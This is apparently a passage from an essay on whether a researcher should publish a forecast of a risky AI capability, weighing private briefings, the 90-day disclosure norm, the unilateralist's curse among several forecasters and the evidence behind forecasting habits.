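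To estimate p, the researcher should first find out who would learn anything new from the forecast. If the leading developers already expect the capability, the forecast won't make them hurry, but it may be news to the people who run power stations. Silence can also provoke reactions, at least when a whole country adopts it. In AI Futures Project's online discussion of its plan, a reader who wanted limits on publishing AI research conceded that if the US government imposed them, other governments would be encouraged to invest more.

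The researcher can also work out which guess is most worth checking. Suppose p is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, so that publishing makes no difference on average. Finding out which is right would lower the expected risk by 0.5 points, because the researcher could then publish only if doing so would reduce the risk. Finding out whether the grid operators would act would lower it by more, 0.75 points, because so much of the benefit depends on them.

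A private briefing for the operators would answer that question. It would also bring most of the benefit straight away, since they could start repairs without any rival hearing the news. The briefing lowers the expected risk by 1.5 points, and publishing lowers it by more only if p is below 10%. Publishing is better than silence if p is below 40%, but the researcher should compare publishing with the best alternative.

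Private briefings have drawbacks too. A 10% chance of a leak would reduce the benefit from 1.5 points to 1.35 when p is 40%. The operators might also ignore a warning that the public can't see, and secrecy leaves the decision to a few insiders, which is what Ngo warns against. As a partial solution, computer security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw in private, then publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it.

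### Asking the others who could publish

The private briefing works only if nobody else publishes, so the unilateralist's curse applies too. Suppose five researchers have made the same forecast and the true value of p is 55%, so publishing would do harm. If their independent estimates of p have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each researcher publishes if their estimate is below 40%, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them publishes.

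If they share their estimates and act on the average, the chance of publication falls to about 1%. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the chance falls only to about 10%.

Giving everyone a veto would be a poor substitute for averaging. If the true p were 25%, publishing would be better than silence. The group would publish 99% of the time if it went by the average, but only 42% of the time if all five members had to agree. A group that lets its most worried member decide will therefore suppress many useful warnings.

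Talking also brings in facts that an average leaves out. One of the five may know that a developer already has the capability, or that the operators ignored a similar warning last year. Each conversation makes a leak a little more likely, so the researcher might start by asking about p without revealing the date.

### Which habits have evidence behind them

Good evidence supports writing down predictions and scoring them, though mostly for plain forecasts. Averaging independent estimates worked well in the key-pressing experiment, but it can't supply knowledge nobody has, which was the problem in the gym study. Controlled trials have the strongest record of revealing harm, as they did with Scared Straight.

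The rest is reasonable advice, but nobody has shown that people who list reactions and calculate a threshold make better decisions than people who don't. Calculating the threshold does let others see which guess the decision depends on and dispute it. Taking small steps first makes sense when waiting does little harm and rivals don't act in the meantime, but neither condition may hold if the forecast has a one-year deadline.

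Ngo supports his preference for cooperation with argument and a handful of episodes. The AI Futures Project reports that writing out its plan in detail often exposed ideas that contradicted each other. That is a good reason to write plans out, but it is the team's own experience and doesn't show whether a government would choose better after reading the result. Leicht's advice is also untested, but if organisations take it before the opening he expects in 2027, people can compare their results with those of the hedgers.
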